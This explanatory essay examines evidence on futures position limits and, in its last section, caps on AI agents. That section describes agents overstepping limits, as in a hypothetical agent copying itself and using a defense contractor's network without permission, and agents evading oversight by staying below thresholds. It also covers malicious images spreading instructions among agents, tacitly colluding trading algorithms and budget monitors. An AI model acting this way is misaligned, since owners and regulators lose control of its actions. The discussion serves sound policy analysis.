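Most tests of the Masters claim use Granger causality, the method that economists also applied to interwar grain prices. The test asks whether knowing what traders did yesterday improves a forecast of today's price change. In its simplest form the economist estimates:

r(t) = a + b·r(t−1) + c·x(t−1) + error

Here r(t) is the percentage change in price on day t, and x(t−1) is the number of contracts the funds bought the day before. The b term allows for any momentum in the price itself. If c differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the funds' trading "Granger-causes" price changes. Real tests include trading and price changes from several past days or weeks.

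Despite its name, the test does not establish causation. A fund's purchases can predict a price rise that they did not cause, for example if the fund buys on news that other traders take a day to absorb. The test can also miss a real effect. Suppose a fund buys 1,000 contracts just before the close and pushes the price up by 1 percent, and the price stays there. The whole effect falls on the day of the purchase, so the purchase does not predict the next day's price change, and c is zero. If the price instead falls back the next morning, c is negative, and the fund appears to lower prices.

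*Order Flows and Financial Investor Impacts in Commodity Futures Markets* (Ready and Ready, 2018) used intraday data and found a statistically strong but temporary link between index traders' orders and prices.

A bubble that takes months to build should be easier to detect than a temporary effect on prices, because funds that bought last week usually buy again this week. Sanders, Irwin and Merrin argued in 2010 that index buying is so predictable that other traders would bet against it if it pushed prices too high.

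### One fund's trades in 13 farm markets

*The 'Necessity' of New Position Limits in Agricultural Futures Markets* (Sanders and Irwin, 2014) uses better data than most studies. A large index fund gave Sanders and Irwin its daily positions in 13 US farm markets from October 2007 to May 2012, which covers 1,176 days in each market. The data included private swaps, which the CFTC's reports on large traders left out. Over this period the fund's holdings in all US markets grew from less than $4 billion to more than $10 billion.

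The study found no link between the fund's trading and price changes. If the fund's orders were moving prices, the expiring contract should have become cheaper relative to the next one on days when the fund "rolled" its position, selling the first and buying the second. The price gap moved the other way. The study concluded that new limits on speculation in farm futures "are unnecessary."

The data do not justify so broad a conclusion. In 2011, on days when the fund changed its position in a market, the average change was 58 contracts, or about 0.1 percent of the day's trading. Even if every purchase pushed prices up, the effect of trades that small would be too slight to distinguish from ordinary price movements. Sanders and Irwin argue that the fund is representative because its total holdings rose and fell with those of the index industry. But they compared the two at the end of each quarter,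 which does not show that the fund and its rivals bought on the same days.

The fund's positions were also smaller than those a cap is meant to restrain. Its corn position averaged about 22,500 contracts in 2011, less than 40 percent of today's federal cap outside the spot month.

In a 2014 letter to the CFTC, *Position limits and Aggregation of Positions*, Irwin and Sanders reported similar results for four energy markets, including in tests over longer periods. The longer tests are a better answer to Masters because they could detect a price that drifts upward for months.

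### Why buying and selling can cancel out

Cheng, Kirilenko and Xiong (2014), in *Convective Risk Flows in Commodity Futures Markets*, showed how a test can find nothing even when it compares trades and prices in the same period. Financial traders change their positions for two reasons. Sometimes they take the other side of a hedger's trade, and sometimes they trade for reasons of their own, such as losses on other investments. A simple version of the model in the paper gives the price change, in percent, as:

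price change = −(u + z) / (h + f)

In this formula, u is the number of contracts that hedgers want to sell, and z is the number that financial traders want to sell. The letters h and f stand for how many contracts each group will buy for every 1 percent fall in the price.

Suppose that when the price falls by 1 percent, farmers and financial traders each buy 500 more contracts, or sell 500 fewer, than they had planned. In one week farmers want to sell 1,000 contracts. The price falls by 1 percent, and financial traders buy 500. In another week financial traders have lost money on mortgages and want to sell 1,000 contracts. The price again falls by 1 percent, but they sell 500. A test that pools the two weeks finds no relation between financial traders' trades and the price, although they caused the whole fall in the second week.

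To isolate the second kind of week, Cheng and colleagues used confidential CFTC data on each large trader's daily positions and the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility that rose sharply during the financial crisis. In farm markets during the crisis, a one-standard-deviation rise in the VIX was associated with a fall of 0.20 standard deviations in index traders' positions and 0.12 in hedge funds' positions. Hedgers took the other side, and prices fell in almost every market. Before the crisis, none of these groups had reacted significantly to the VIX.

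Hedgers might have wanted to trade less in a crisis anyway, which would produce a similar pattern. The best evidence against this explanation is that index traders whose own credit looked weakest cut their positions most.

The paper supports the argument that forced selling can push prices down, but it gives only an upper bound on how far the selling moved them. It doesn't show that index funds pushed prices up in 2007 and early 2008. The effect may also occur only in a severe crisis. *Does Financial Stress Affect Commodity Futures Traders' Positions?* (Du, Nesmith and Heppe, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, used public weekly data from 2006 to 2022. It found the same shift of risk from speculators to producers in 2008 but none during the pandemic, when financial stress was milder and shorter.

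Researchers also disagree about whether commodity-linked notes affect commodity prices. Banks sell these notes to investors and hedge them by buying futures. Henderson, Pearson and Wang found that commodity prices rose in the two days after a launch, and Cheng and colleagues cite this as further evidence of price impact. Ready and Ready re-examined those launches and concluded that the rises were too large for such small hedging trades to explain.

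### One large trader inside a group

Studies of whole groups of traders can also miss the effect of a single large trader. In *Is Speculation Destabilizing?* (2009), the CFTC economists Celso Brunetti and Bahattin Büyükşahin ran Granger tests on futures for crude oil, natural gas, corn, interest rates and a stock index, using daily positions from 2005 to March 2009. Hedge funds' trades did not predict price changes, except in the stock index, and greater activity by hedge funds and swap dealers led to lower volatility.

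The natural gas data covered the whole of Amaranth's rise and collapse, but the test could hardly have detected the fund's effect on the market. It used the net position of all hedge funds, so Amaranth's contracts partly cancelled those of Centaurus, a hedge fund that took the other side. It also covered only the contract nearest to expiry, while Amaranth's largest bets in the summer of 2006 were on the following winter. Hedge funds as a group may well have calmed the gas market even though one of them distorted it.

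Measuring "excessive" speculation is a further problem. The usual yardstick is an index that Holbrook Working, the analyst who opposed the 1936 limits, devised in 1960. It compares speculation with the amount that hedgers need. When hedgers are net short, the formula is:

T = 1 + speculators' short positions / hedgers' long and short positions

If hedgers are short 100 contracts and long 40, they need speculators to buy 60. Suppose speculators are long 80 and short 20. Working's T is then 1 + 20/140, or 1.14, meaning 14 percent more speculation than necessary. The figure for crude oil in 2008 was 1.41, comparable to past figures for farm markets. T describes the whole market, so it cannot show whether the excess belongs to one trader or a thousand.

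The CFTC's economists reviewed this literature while the agency was working on its 2013 proposal. The agency declined to release their draft, but Conaway (2016), then chairman of the House Agriculture Committee, published it in *Statement on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission Position Limits Literature Review*. The draft found that a study's conclusion tended to depend on its method. Granger tests mostly found no harm, studies of prices moving together mostly found some, and models of supply and demand had mixed results. "All the empirical studies on this question have drawbacks, and none is conclusive," the economists wrote. They still thought that more speculators should generally improve prices and make them less volatile, with exceptions in some markets and in times of financial stress.

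### Studies of limits that changed

In a memorandum of August 21, 2009, which Till quotes, the CFTC's economists found "little evidence" that volatility in energy or farm markets changed when exchanges replaced limits with accountability levels, or when the size of a limit changed.

The finding is plausible, but it is weak evidence about limits that constrain traders. Exchanges switched to accountability levels in markets they considered deep, and regulators raised caps as trading grew. Few traders in such markets were probably near the old caps, so removing or raising them probably had little effect.

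The clearest American case of a cap that did restrain someone came the same month, when the CFTC withdrew letters that had let two managers of index products, Deutsche Bank and Gresham, exceed the federal caps on corn, wheat and soybeans. Donohue (2010), CME Group's chief executive, reported in a letter, *Comment for Proposed Rule 75 FR 4143*, that both firms had to cut their positions and that Deutsche Bank said it would move to a wheat contract in Paris. A natural gas fund that expected tighter limits shifted 20 to 25 percent of its futures into private swaps.

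Donohue was lobbying against new limits and chose examples that supported his case. The examples are still specific and resemble Amaranth's move from NYMEX to ICE, but they do not show whether prices in Chicago changed.

Exchanges also disagreed about the effects of the conditional limit on natural gas, which gives a higher cap to traders who hold no physically delivered contracts. According to Markets Media, CME Group said that after the rule began in February 2010, trading in the last half hour of its physically delivered contract had fallen. ICE, whose cash-settled contract gained from the rule, answered that gas prices had been lower and less volatile in the 17 months since. Both claims could be true, but neither separates the rule's effect from other changes in the gas market, and each exchange had a commercial interest in the rule.

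The best-designed recent study is about a related rule, the cap on the size of a single order. In 2018 an exchange raised that cap from 2,500 contracts to 10,000 in some US farm futures and left it unchanged in others. *Maximum order size and market quality* (Peng, Hu and Robe, 2024) compares the two groups to measure the effect. The number of contracts available at the best prices rose dramatically and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, while volatility stayed relatively stable. A cap on orders is looser than a cap on positions, since a trader can send several orders, but most of the evidence on position limits lacks a comparison between markets where a rule changed and similar ones where it did not.

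Research on currencies is less direct. Chang, Gau and colleagues (2013), in *The effectiveness of position limits*, found that speculators' trades helped yen and euro futures prices absorb new information, while hedgers' trades slowed it. They inferred what limits might do from these results, without observing a change in limits.

### Chinese stock index futures

When futures on the CSI 300 index of Chinese shares began trading in April 2010, the exchange capped speculators at 100 contracts, worth 60 million yuan at an index level of 2,000. In *Position Limit for the CSI 300 Stock Index Futures Market*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues estimated how far the cap could safely be raised. They measured how much orders moved the price over 18 trading days in August and September 2010, then applied Dutt and Harris's method for setting limits on cash-settled contracts. If regulators would tolerate a sudden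 price change of 2 percent, the cap could be 371 contracts in normal conditions and 223 when trading was thin.

In a computer simulation of the market, raising the cap from 100 to 300 improved trading conditions significantly, and raising it further added little. The simulated price never moved by more than 2 percent in five seconds. The exchange raised the cap to 300 in May 2012, three months after receiving the report.

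The result is only as reliable as the rules the researchers wrote for the simulated traders. The cap of 371 is also sensitive to market conditions, since it was 40 percent lower on a bad day than on a normal one.

In September 2015, after a stock market crash, the exchange tightened its rules. It treated anyone who opened more than 10 contracts in a day as trading abnormally, and it raised the fee on same-day trades to 0.23 percent of their value. Caixin Global's *China Plans to Relax Curbs on Stock-Index Futures* (2017) reports that trading fell by about 90 percent on the day the rule took effect. By June 2016, the volume of CSI 300 futures was 0.5 percent of its level a year earlier.

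Han and Liang (2017), in *Index Futures Trading Restrictions and Spot Market Quality*, compared shares in the affected indexes with shares outside them, before and after the restrictions. Trading conditions worsened for the index shares, particularly after the September rules. They attribute this to some investors who had been selling index futures to hedge their share purchases against a general fall, and who stopped buying when they could no longer hedge.

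This is good evidence that almost closing a futures market harms the underlying market, but much weaker evidence against ordinary position limits. He, Liu-Chen and colleagues (2020) note in *Price discovery and spillover dynamics in the Chinese stock index futures market* that the threshold restricted how much a trader could trade in a day. It also came with punitive fees.

### Small stakes on prediction markets

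PredictIt, an American political betting site, long capped each trader at $850 per contract. It also charged high fees, blocked automatic trading and allowed only one account per person. *Understanding Market Functionality and Trading Success*, a study of its markets on the 2016 Iowa caucuses, concludes that these rules kept out everyone but small investors.

A low cap might make prices less accurate by stopping well-informed traders from betting heavily, or more accurate by stopping one rich trader from moving the odds. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University compared prediction markets during the 2024 presidential election. Mammoth Times' *The Liquidity Paradox* (2026), a promotional article, reports that the markets with the most money were the least accurate, and its headline credits PredictIt's cap for that platform's accuracy. But the platforms also differed in their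 fees, customers and rules, so the comparison can't isolate the cap's effect.

A better test would compare PredictIt's accuracy before and after its cap changed. In July 2025 the CFTC let it raise the cap to $3,500, according to Bloomberg Law's *PredictIt Says It Can Expand Political Trades With CFTC Deal* (2025). But the same agreement removed a limit of 5,000 traders per market, so any change in accuracy since then could come from larger stakes or from more traders.

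### Why evidence on manipulation is thin

None of these studies counts corners, because corners are too rare for ordinary statistics. Suppose a market without a cap has one every 20 years on average. If a regulator imposes a cap and no corner occurs in the next 20 years, that is weak evidence that the cap worked, because there was a 37 percent chance of seeing none without it. It would take about 60 years without a corner to bring that chance down to 5 percent. Pooling data from many markets would shorten the wait, but only if some of them had no cap.

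The longer historical record does little to show whether caps prevent corners. Pirrong's 124 American corners and squeezes all took place before 1922, and large corners have been much rarer since the first federal caps of 1938. But the Grain Futures Act of 1922, daily reports on large traders from 1923 and the stronger law against manipulation that Congress passed in 1936 all came before the caps, and any of them could have discouraged corners. Corners that were deterred don't appear in the record, so nobody can tell which rule deterred them.

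Studies also tend to use measures poorly suited to detecting squeezes. A squeeze distorts the price of one contract for a few days or weeks, so it barely changes average volatility over a year. Salomon Brothers' squeeze in 1991 moved the price of one Treasury note by at most a quarter of a percent. The price gap between the expiring contract and the next one, or between the delivery point and other locations, would be a more sensitive measure.

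Regulators and exchanges usually change limits because the market has changed, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the limits themselves. In 2025 Taiwan's futures exchange cut the limit on institutions' index options from 85,000 contracts to 70,000 "in response to current market conditions" (TAIFEX, 2025). If an exchange tightens its caps when it expects trouble, low caps will coincide with high volatility even if they reduce it. Similarly, loosening caps in calm, growing markets will look harmless whether or not it is.

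The effect of the US increase in farm position limits is also hard to isolate. The advocacy group IATP noted that corn had risen from $3.26 a bushel two weeks before the CFTC's October 2020 vote to about $7, and cited a broker who expected higher limits to increase volatility. But China was buying more corn at the time, and a drought had reduced Brazil's exports.

Taiwan may offer a way around this. In July 2026 its exchange raised the limit on index futures and announced new limits for 51 single-share futures, five of them lower and the rest higher (TAIFEX 2026). A researcher could compare shares whose limits rose with similar shares whose limits did not change.

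US law stops the CFTC from publishing individual traders' positions, so outside researchers usually rely on totals for "commercial" and "noncommercial" traders. These totals don't cleanly separate hedging from speculation, because commercial firms sometimes speculate and funds sometimes hedge.

### Who paid for the studies

| Work | What it tends to support | Who funded it, supplied data or used it |
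|---|---|---|
| CFTC economists on five markets | Speculators calm prices | CFTC economists wrote it, and CME Group submitted it to the agency |
| Sanders and Irwin | New farm limits are unnecessary | An index fund supplied its positions |
| Cheng and colleagues | Funds can move prices | One author worked for the CFTC and one under contract to it; the third had a grant from the Smith Richardson Foundation |
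| Till | Limits have little effect | Her institute works in partnership with large financial institutions |
| Wei and colleagues | A higher Chinese cap | The futures exchange ran the project with them and supplied data; Chinese and Australian public bodies gave grants |
| Han and Liang | Severe curbs do harm | Chinese public research funds |

Interested parties also chose which studies the CFTC saw. ISDA and SIFMA, the trade associations that had defeated the 2011 rule, attached an analysis by Pirrong to a 2014 comment letter. Better Markets, which favors limits, submitted a list of studies under a title that referred to evidence of speculation's "negative impact". The draft that Conaway released noted that many of the industry's submissions relied on Granger tests, the method most likely to show no effect.

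A study isn't wrong just because the people behind it have a stake in the result. The CFTC wanted to defend its position limits in 2009 and afterwards, yet its own economists produced some of the findings that opponents of the limits quoted most. Selective citation matters more, because a reader who saw only one side's list of studies would think the question was settled.

### Caps in the spot month

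The dispute over index funds has little bearing on spot-month caps, because index funds leave the expiring contract before delivery. The fund that Sanders and Irwin studied rolled most of its positions between the 8th and 15th of the month, so tests of its trades cannot show whether a trader who holds the expiring contract to the end can squeeze sellers.

The case for caps on positions in expiring contracts rests on the limited supply available for delivery and on episodes such as silver in 1980. That is enough to justify a cap, even without a statistical study, because speculators lose little by having to leave. Anyone who still expects the price of corn to rise can hold the next month's contract instead, and hedgers can get an exemption. The evidence that caps do harm is also modest, consisting mainly of CME Group's figures on late trading in gas and complaints from European exchanges about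 very small contracts.

However, the evidence doesn't support any particular cap. The usual cap, 25 percent of deliverable supply, is a rule of thumb, and no study has compared markets with caps of 15, 25 and 40 percent.

### Caps in all months

Caps on positions in all months need stronger evidence to justify them, because they can keep out speculators whom hedgers depend on for most of a contract's life. They are a poor remedy for a general rise in prices like that of 2007 and 2008. Most tests find that index money had no lasting effect on prices, and any effect would have come from many investors at once. European gas prices also spiked in 2022 while a cap was in place.

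A stronger reason for these caps is that, in rare cases, one trader holds a far larger position than anyone else. Amaranth's trading moved natural gas prices sharply on particular days, which is compatible with the findings on hedge funds as a group. A cap meant for such a trader can be high enough that ordinary speculators never reach it, which would also avoid most of the damage that very tight restrictions did in China.

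The other reason for caps is to limit forced selling, but the 2008 crisis suggests a limit to how much they can help. Cheng and colleagues found that many funds sold at the same time because they had all lost money elsewhere. Caps would have reduced the total selling only if some funds held more than the cap. The CFTC could measure this with data it already has, and publish how many traders come close to each cap and how prices move when one of them has to sell.

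## Caps on what one AI agent may accumulate

The traders in the cases so far were people and firms. AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own for a person or firm, now also buy goods, place trades and rent computing power. An owner or a regulator could cap the money an agent spends, the exposure it holds in a market, or the computing power and online services it uses.

Most caps on AI agents in 2026 protect the owner from the agent's mistakes. Caps that work like position limits, protecting the rest of the market from the agent, are still mostly proposals.

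### Spending limits

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, in September 2025. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user tells an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale and spend no more than $1,000. The user signs a digital mandate that lists these conditions. When the agent finds tickets, it sends the mandate with the order. The merchant checks the order against the conditions, and the firm that supplies the card details checks the payment.

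AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so merchants and payment firms must run these checks in ordinary code, not in a language model. An agent also can't present a mandate again until it has received a rejection of its previous attempt, which stops it from buying twice with one approval.

The protocol is meant to prove that the user authorized a purchase and to provide evidence if something goes wrong. Mastercard developed a similar system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes its aim as knowing that an agent does what its user asked "and nothing more".

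A mandate limits a single purchase but not the total a group of agents accumulates. If 1,000 users each send an agent to buy two tickets for a concert with 2,000 seats, the agents can buy every seat without any of them spending more than $1,000. The protocol also does not currently cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, sells wallets for AI agents. The owner caps an agent's spending per session and can control individual transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. A per-session cap alone doesn't limit total spending over many sessions.

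Amazon's payment service for agents also has spending limits. HKU SPACE's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* explains that a model may misread a response as permission to spend, or pay twice after an unexpected retry. The limits therefore must operate outside the model.

### Quotas for computing power

Companies that sell access to AI models generally limit how many requests a customer can make and how many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) the customer can use in a given time. These quotas divide capacity among customers and apply to a customer's account, which may run one agent or hundreds.

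*Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes a budget for the agent, covering tokens, calls to outside services and running time. The system can show the agent its remaining budget, but the agent may ignore this. A separate monitor therefore checks usage after each action and stops the agent if it has exceeded the budget.

The monitor can count a call's tokens only after the call ends. If an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens has used 95,000 and its next call uses 20,000, it ends at 115,000. Dividing the budget among ten agents increases the possible overrun, because each agent's last call can take it over its 10,000-token share. If every last call uses 20,000 tokens, the total overrun could be almost 200,000. A monitor could avoid this by reserving the most tokens each call could use before allowing it, but this would leave some of the budget unused.

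### Limits on trading agents

Position limits already apply to an agent's futures trades, because regulators count positions by who owns or controls the account, regardless of what software places the orders. In the United States, the SEC's 2010 market access rule also requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a customer's preset credit or capital threshold.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes limits on an agent's authority to trade. An owner could let an agent buy and sell shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple but not options or futures. The system would refuse any other order, even if the brokerage account allowed it. It could also cap the value of each order, the size of each position, gross and net exposure, daily losses, and the number of orders.

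The gross cap would cover spreads like Amaranth's, which a net cap misses. A cap on daily losses protects the agent's owner but is riskier for the market. If agents close their positions when they reach the cap, one fall in the price could make many of them sell at once, as margin calls do.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) ties an agent's cap to its test results. The cap limits the agent's exposure, measured as the sum of the penalties on all the contracts it holds. Each agent has scores for several kinds of robustness, and its lowest score determines its tier and therefore its cap. An agent with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 gets the cap for 0.4. The scores also decay over time, so an agent that nobody retests falls toward the lowest tier.

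The paper proves that no agent's exposure can exceed a bound set by its tier, because the system's rules stop an agent from accepting contracts above its tier. The bound does not limit what ten agents could owe together.

| Cap | Status | What it applies to | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | Published protocol | One instruction from a user | Purchases the user did not approve |
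| Coinbase wallet limit | Commercial product | One session or transaction | Overspending |
| *Agent Contracts* budget | Proposal | One agent or workflow | Runaway use of computing power |
| Futures position limit | Law and exchange rules | One person, including accounts under common control | Corners and disorderly prices |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | Proposal | One agent's authority to trade | Trades beyond what the owner allowed |
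| *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* | Proposal | One agent | Commitments beyond the agent's tested robustness |

### One agent with 100 units, or ten with 10

Suppose one agent holds 100 of the 120 available units of a scarce resource, such as hours on a particular kind of chip. Other users need 50 units but can find only 20 elsewhere, so they must buy 30 from the agent at whatever price it sets. If a cap of 10 units per agent divides the holding among ten independent agents, none of them has this power, because a user who refuses one agent's price can turn to the holders of the other 110 units.

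A cap does less about a rush in which many agents buy or sell together. Suppose ten agents trade a contract, and each is either long 10 or short 10 with equal probability. Each position then has a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a quantity varies around its average, of exactly 10. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' positions, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. The standard deviation of the total is:

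total variation = 10·√(10 + 90ρ)

The 10 inside the root comes from the agents' individual variation, and the 90 is the number of ways to pair each agent with one of the other nine. A single agent that is either long 100 or short 100 has a standard deviation of 100, so ten agents that always match are no steadier than one.

The table extends the calculation to 100 agents with a cap of 1 unit each, and to an unlimited number of agents with ever smaller caps.

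| Correlation ρ | 1 agent | 10 agents | 100 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 32 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 44 | 33 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 74 | 71 | 71 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5 between agents, tightening the cap from 10 units to 1 hardly reduces the variation. Making the agents less alike works better. With the cap still at 10, cutting the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the variation from 74 to 44.

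The standard deviation also doesn't show how often the worst case occurs. Suppose all ten agents follow the same signal half the time, and otherwise each decides independently. The correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 74, as in the table. But at least half the time, the ten agents together are long 100 or short 100, like the single agent.

The example assumes that the total stays at 100 after the cap. If only four agents were available, a cap of 10 would cut the total to 40. In some markets, human speculators are few enough, and need enough money, that a cap reduces their total. But a developer can copy a software agent cheaply, so a cap on each agent may not reduce their total unless something limits the number of agents or the money behind them.

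### Why separate agents may act alike

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because the most advanced models are so expensive to develop. Agents built on the same model can share its biases and security flaws. Different models may also behave alike, since developers train them on overlapping data and sometimes on other models' output.

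The paper's main market example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies found that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues warn that such a crash could be more severe if many apparently different agents relied on the same few models to make decisions.

That copies of a model will trade alike is a reasonable inference rather than a measurement. Two copies can take opposite positions if their owners give them different information or goals. For example, a pension fund's agent may buy what a grain merchant's agent sells, even if the same model runs both.

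An attack could suddenly raise the correlation between agents' positions. According to Hammond and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied simulated networks of up to one million agents and found that one malicious image could spread harmful instructions through their routine exchanges, in a number of steps that grew only logarithmically with the number of agents. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, the image would reach a million agents in about 20 steps. A cap would still limit what each agent could hold, but the agents' positions would no longer be independent.

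Hammond and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, using a wider variety of models, updating them at different times, and limiting how many agents interact. The last would cap the number of agents, which a cap on each agent's holdings does not limit. All three have drawbacks. For example, a bank that knows one model is more reliable than the others won't want to use a worse one for the sake of variety, since most of the benefit goes to the rest of the market.

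### Quotas for groups of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, goes further and proposes limits on groups of agents. It suggests that artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do any task people routinely do, may first emerge from many limited agents working together. In its example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyzes them, and a fourth coordinates the work and writes the financial report. A cap on what each agent can do would not restrain the group, because agents can delegate tasks they cannot do themselves.

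The paper recommends preventing any single agent, coordinator, owner or group from accumulating outsized power or computing capacity. It proposes automatic monitoring of markets for agents. If an agent monopolizes computing power or creates new agents too quickly, the system could isolate it and impose a strict quota.

A quota of this kind resembles an accountability level, because it takes effect only after an agent has built up a large holding. In silver and natural gas, an order to reduce a position could push down the price or move the position elsewhere. Computing power is easier to limit at that stage, because an agent that loses its quota has no stock to dump on the market. But its unfinished work stops, which could be dangerous if the agent is managing an electricity network or other people's investments.

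Tomašev and colleagues also expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they suggest thresholds that participants cannot see. Position limits are public because traders need to know the cap to obey it. Someone running many agents could also discover a secret threshold by testing it with a few of them. India's exchanges offer a better model, since the cap on index options is public but the exchanges check positions at random times during the day.

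In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose sharing resources by auction, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user's agent would start with the same amount of a special currency and bid for things like computing power, data and priority for its tasks. The result would count as fair if no user preferred another's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

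The paper itself cautions that equal budgets may not produce equal results, because a more capable agent may bid better or get more out of what it buys. Equal budgets are also weaker than a cap because they limit only what an agent can spend at the start. An agent that sells services could later accumulate far more than the others.

Any such system also needs someone to enforce it. Both papers acknowledge the problem of scale, since agents may act too fast for people to supervise. The safety paper adds that powerful interests, or the agents themselves, could capture a central enforcement system.

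### Trading algorithms that learn to hold back

The clearest experimental evidence that separate algorithms can act as one comes from a simulated financial market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). The speculators in this market have private information about what an asset is worth. Trading heavily on this information reveals it by moving the price, so trading cautiously is profitable. Competition normally undermines this caution, because each speculator has a reason to trade before the others do.

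Dou and colleagues first worked out in theory when speculators could keep profits above the competitive level, then replaced the speculators in the model with learning algorithms. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, notes that the algorithms used Q-learning and played the same trading game repeatedly. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each action in each situation, adjusts that score according to the profit earned, and comes to choose the highest-scoring actions more often.

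The algorithms earned profits above the competitive level in two ways, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

One mechanism is a price trigger. Suppose, for illustration, that two algorithms each earn 10 a day by placing small orders. If one trades aggressively, it earns 14 that day, but the unusual price leads the other to trade aggressively too, and each then earns 6 a day. The first algorithm gains 4 once and loses 4 on every later day, so it learns to hold back. The mechanism works when there is little random trading, because the other algorithm can then tell from the price that somebody has broken the pattern.

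Algorithms can come to act together either by punishing deviations or through shared learning biases, according to Fair Observer's summary of the research. Such a bias can arise when an aggressive order loses money through bad luck and an algorithm gives up on such orders too soon. If all the algorithms learn in the same way, they all become too cautious.

A position limit would do little to stop trading algorithms from holding back together, because they profit by trading less than they would if they competed. Ten algorithms could do this without any of them coming near a cap of 10 units. The cap would prevent one algorithm from dominating the market but would not make the ten compete.

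Aaron Brown argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper's abstract denies any agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word, but the loss of competition is real. This matters for regulation because the CFTC's aggregation rules cover traders who have an agreement, and these algorithms have none. A regulator that combined their positions anyway would be adding up strangers' positions, as Judge Markey feared in the Hunt soybean case.

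The result does not transfer directly to the agents companies use in 2026, because Q-learning programs are much simpler than language models and learn by repeating the same game many times. A language model might reach such a strategy faster, since it can reason about rivals, or might never settle into one because its instructions keep changing. The experiment supports the claim that separate algorithms can behave as one, but its algorithms do so by holding back. It does not test whether algorithms will rush into the same trade.

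### Agents that share a limited resource

When agents draw on a common resource, a cap on each one works only if somebody also controls the number of agents. Suppose a shared pool holds 100 units of computing credit, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to 100. The agents can use 50 units a month indefinitely, so a cap of 5 each is right for ten agents. If another ten join and the cap stays at 5, they can together empty the pool in a month without exceeding their caps.

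The agents could also restrain themselves. Tomašev and colleagues cite work by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which groups of agents had to balance using a common resource against preserving it.

Hammond and colleagues describe a related experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), which tested how far language models cooperate. The experiment used separate populations of agents based on Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The agents repeatedly chose between helping others and keeping resources for themselves, and later generations could inherit successful strategies.

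| Model behind the population | How often agents cooperated |
|---|---|
| Claude | About 80 to 90 percent, steady across generations |
| GPT-4 | About 70 percent at first, then declining |
| Gemini | Often below 60 percent, and volatile |

*Figures as Hammond and colleagues report them.*

The models in this test are old by the standards of late 2026, so their ranking is probably a poor guide to current ones. The more useful finding is that the choice of model shaped how a whole population behaved. This supports the concern about many agents sharing one model, though the experiment measured cooperation, not whether agents bought or sold at the same time.

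Cooperation is also not always desirable. Agents that share a pool of computing power should cooperate, but ten agents that each own a tenth of the supply should compete. A population that cooperated 90 percent of the time might manage the pool well but also keep prices high for everyone outside the group.

Agents may also be able to give resources to one another. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) simulates worlds in which each agent has a stock of energy. Agents use energy for every model call and each day they take part, gain it by completing tasks, and can send it to one another. An agent whose energy reaches zero drops out. Transfers don't change the total energy, so if such a world capped each agent's stock, an agent near the cap could give its surplus to an ally and ask for it back later. A cap on stocks therefore needs a limit on transfers or a rule that counts allies' stocks together.

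### Who is one participant?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who asks an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Some of these agents use a defense contractor's network without permission, and several no longer exist by the time investigators arrive. The original agent and its copies could count as one actor or as eighteen.

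The paper separates the problem of "thin" identity, which connects each action to a responsible human, from that of "thick" identity, which distinguishes one AI actor from another by its lasting and coherent goals so that the law can penalize the right one.

A regulator choosing how to apply a cap faces the same question. Suppose eight firms each have five agents working for them. Of the 40 agents, 20 run on one model and 20 on another, and the cap is 10 units per participant.

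| Who counts as one participant | Number of participants | Most they can hold together |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 40 | 400 units |
| Each owner | 8 | 80 units |
| Each model | 2 | 20 units |

A cap on each agent is almost useless against a determined owner, who can always create more agents. The best starting point is to cap the combined holdings of each owner's agents, following the aggregation rules for futures, because a firm that directs five agents can make them act together. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a permanent digital identity tied to its legal owner.

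Owners can use false names too, as Salomon Brothers did. For some purposes, *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests "proof of personhood", a check that a real and unique human is behind an account. One method relies on people vouching for those they know, and another scans the iris of the eye. Such a check would stop one person from inventing a hundred users, but a hundred real people could still lend their identities to somebody else.

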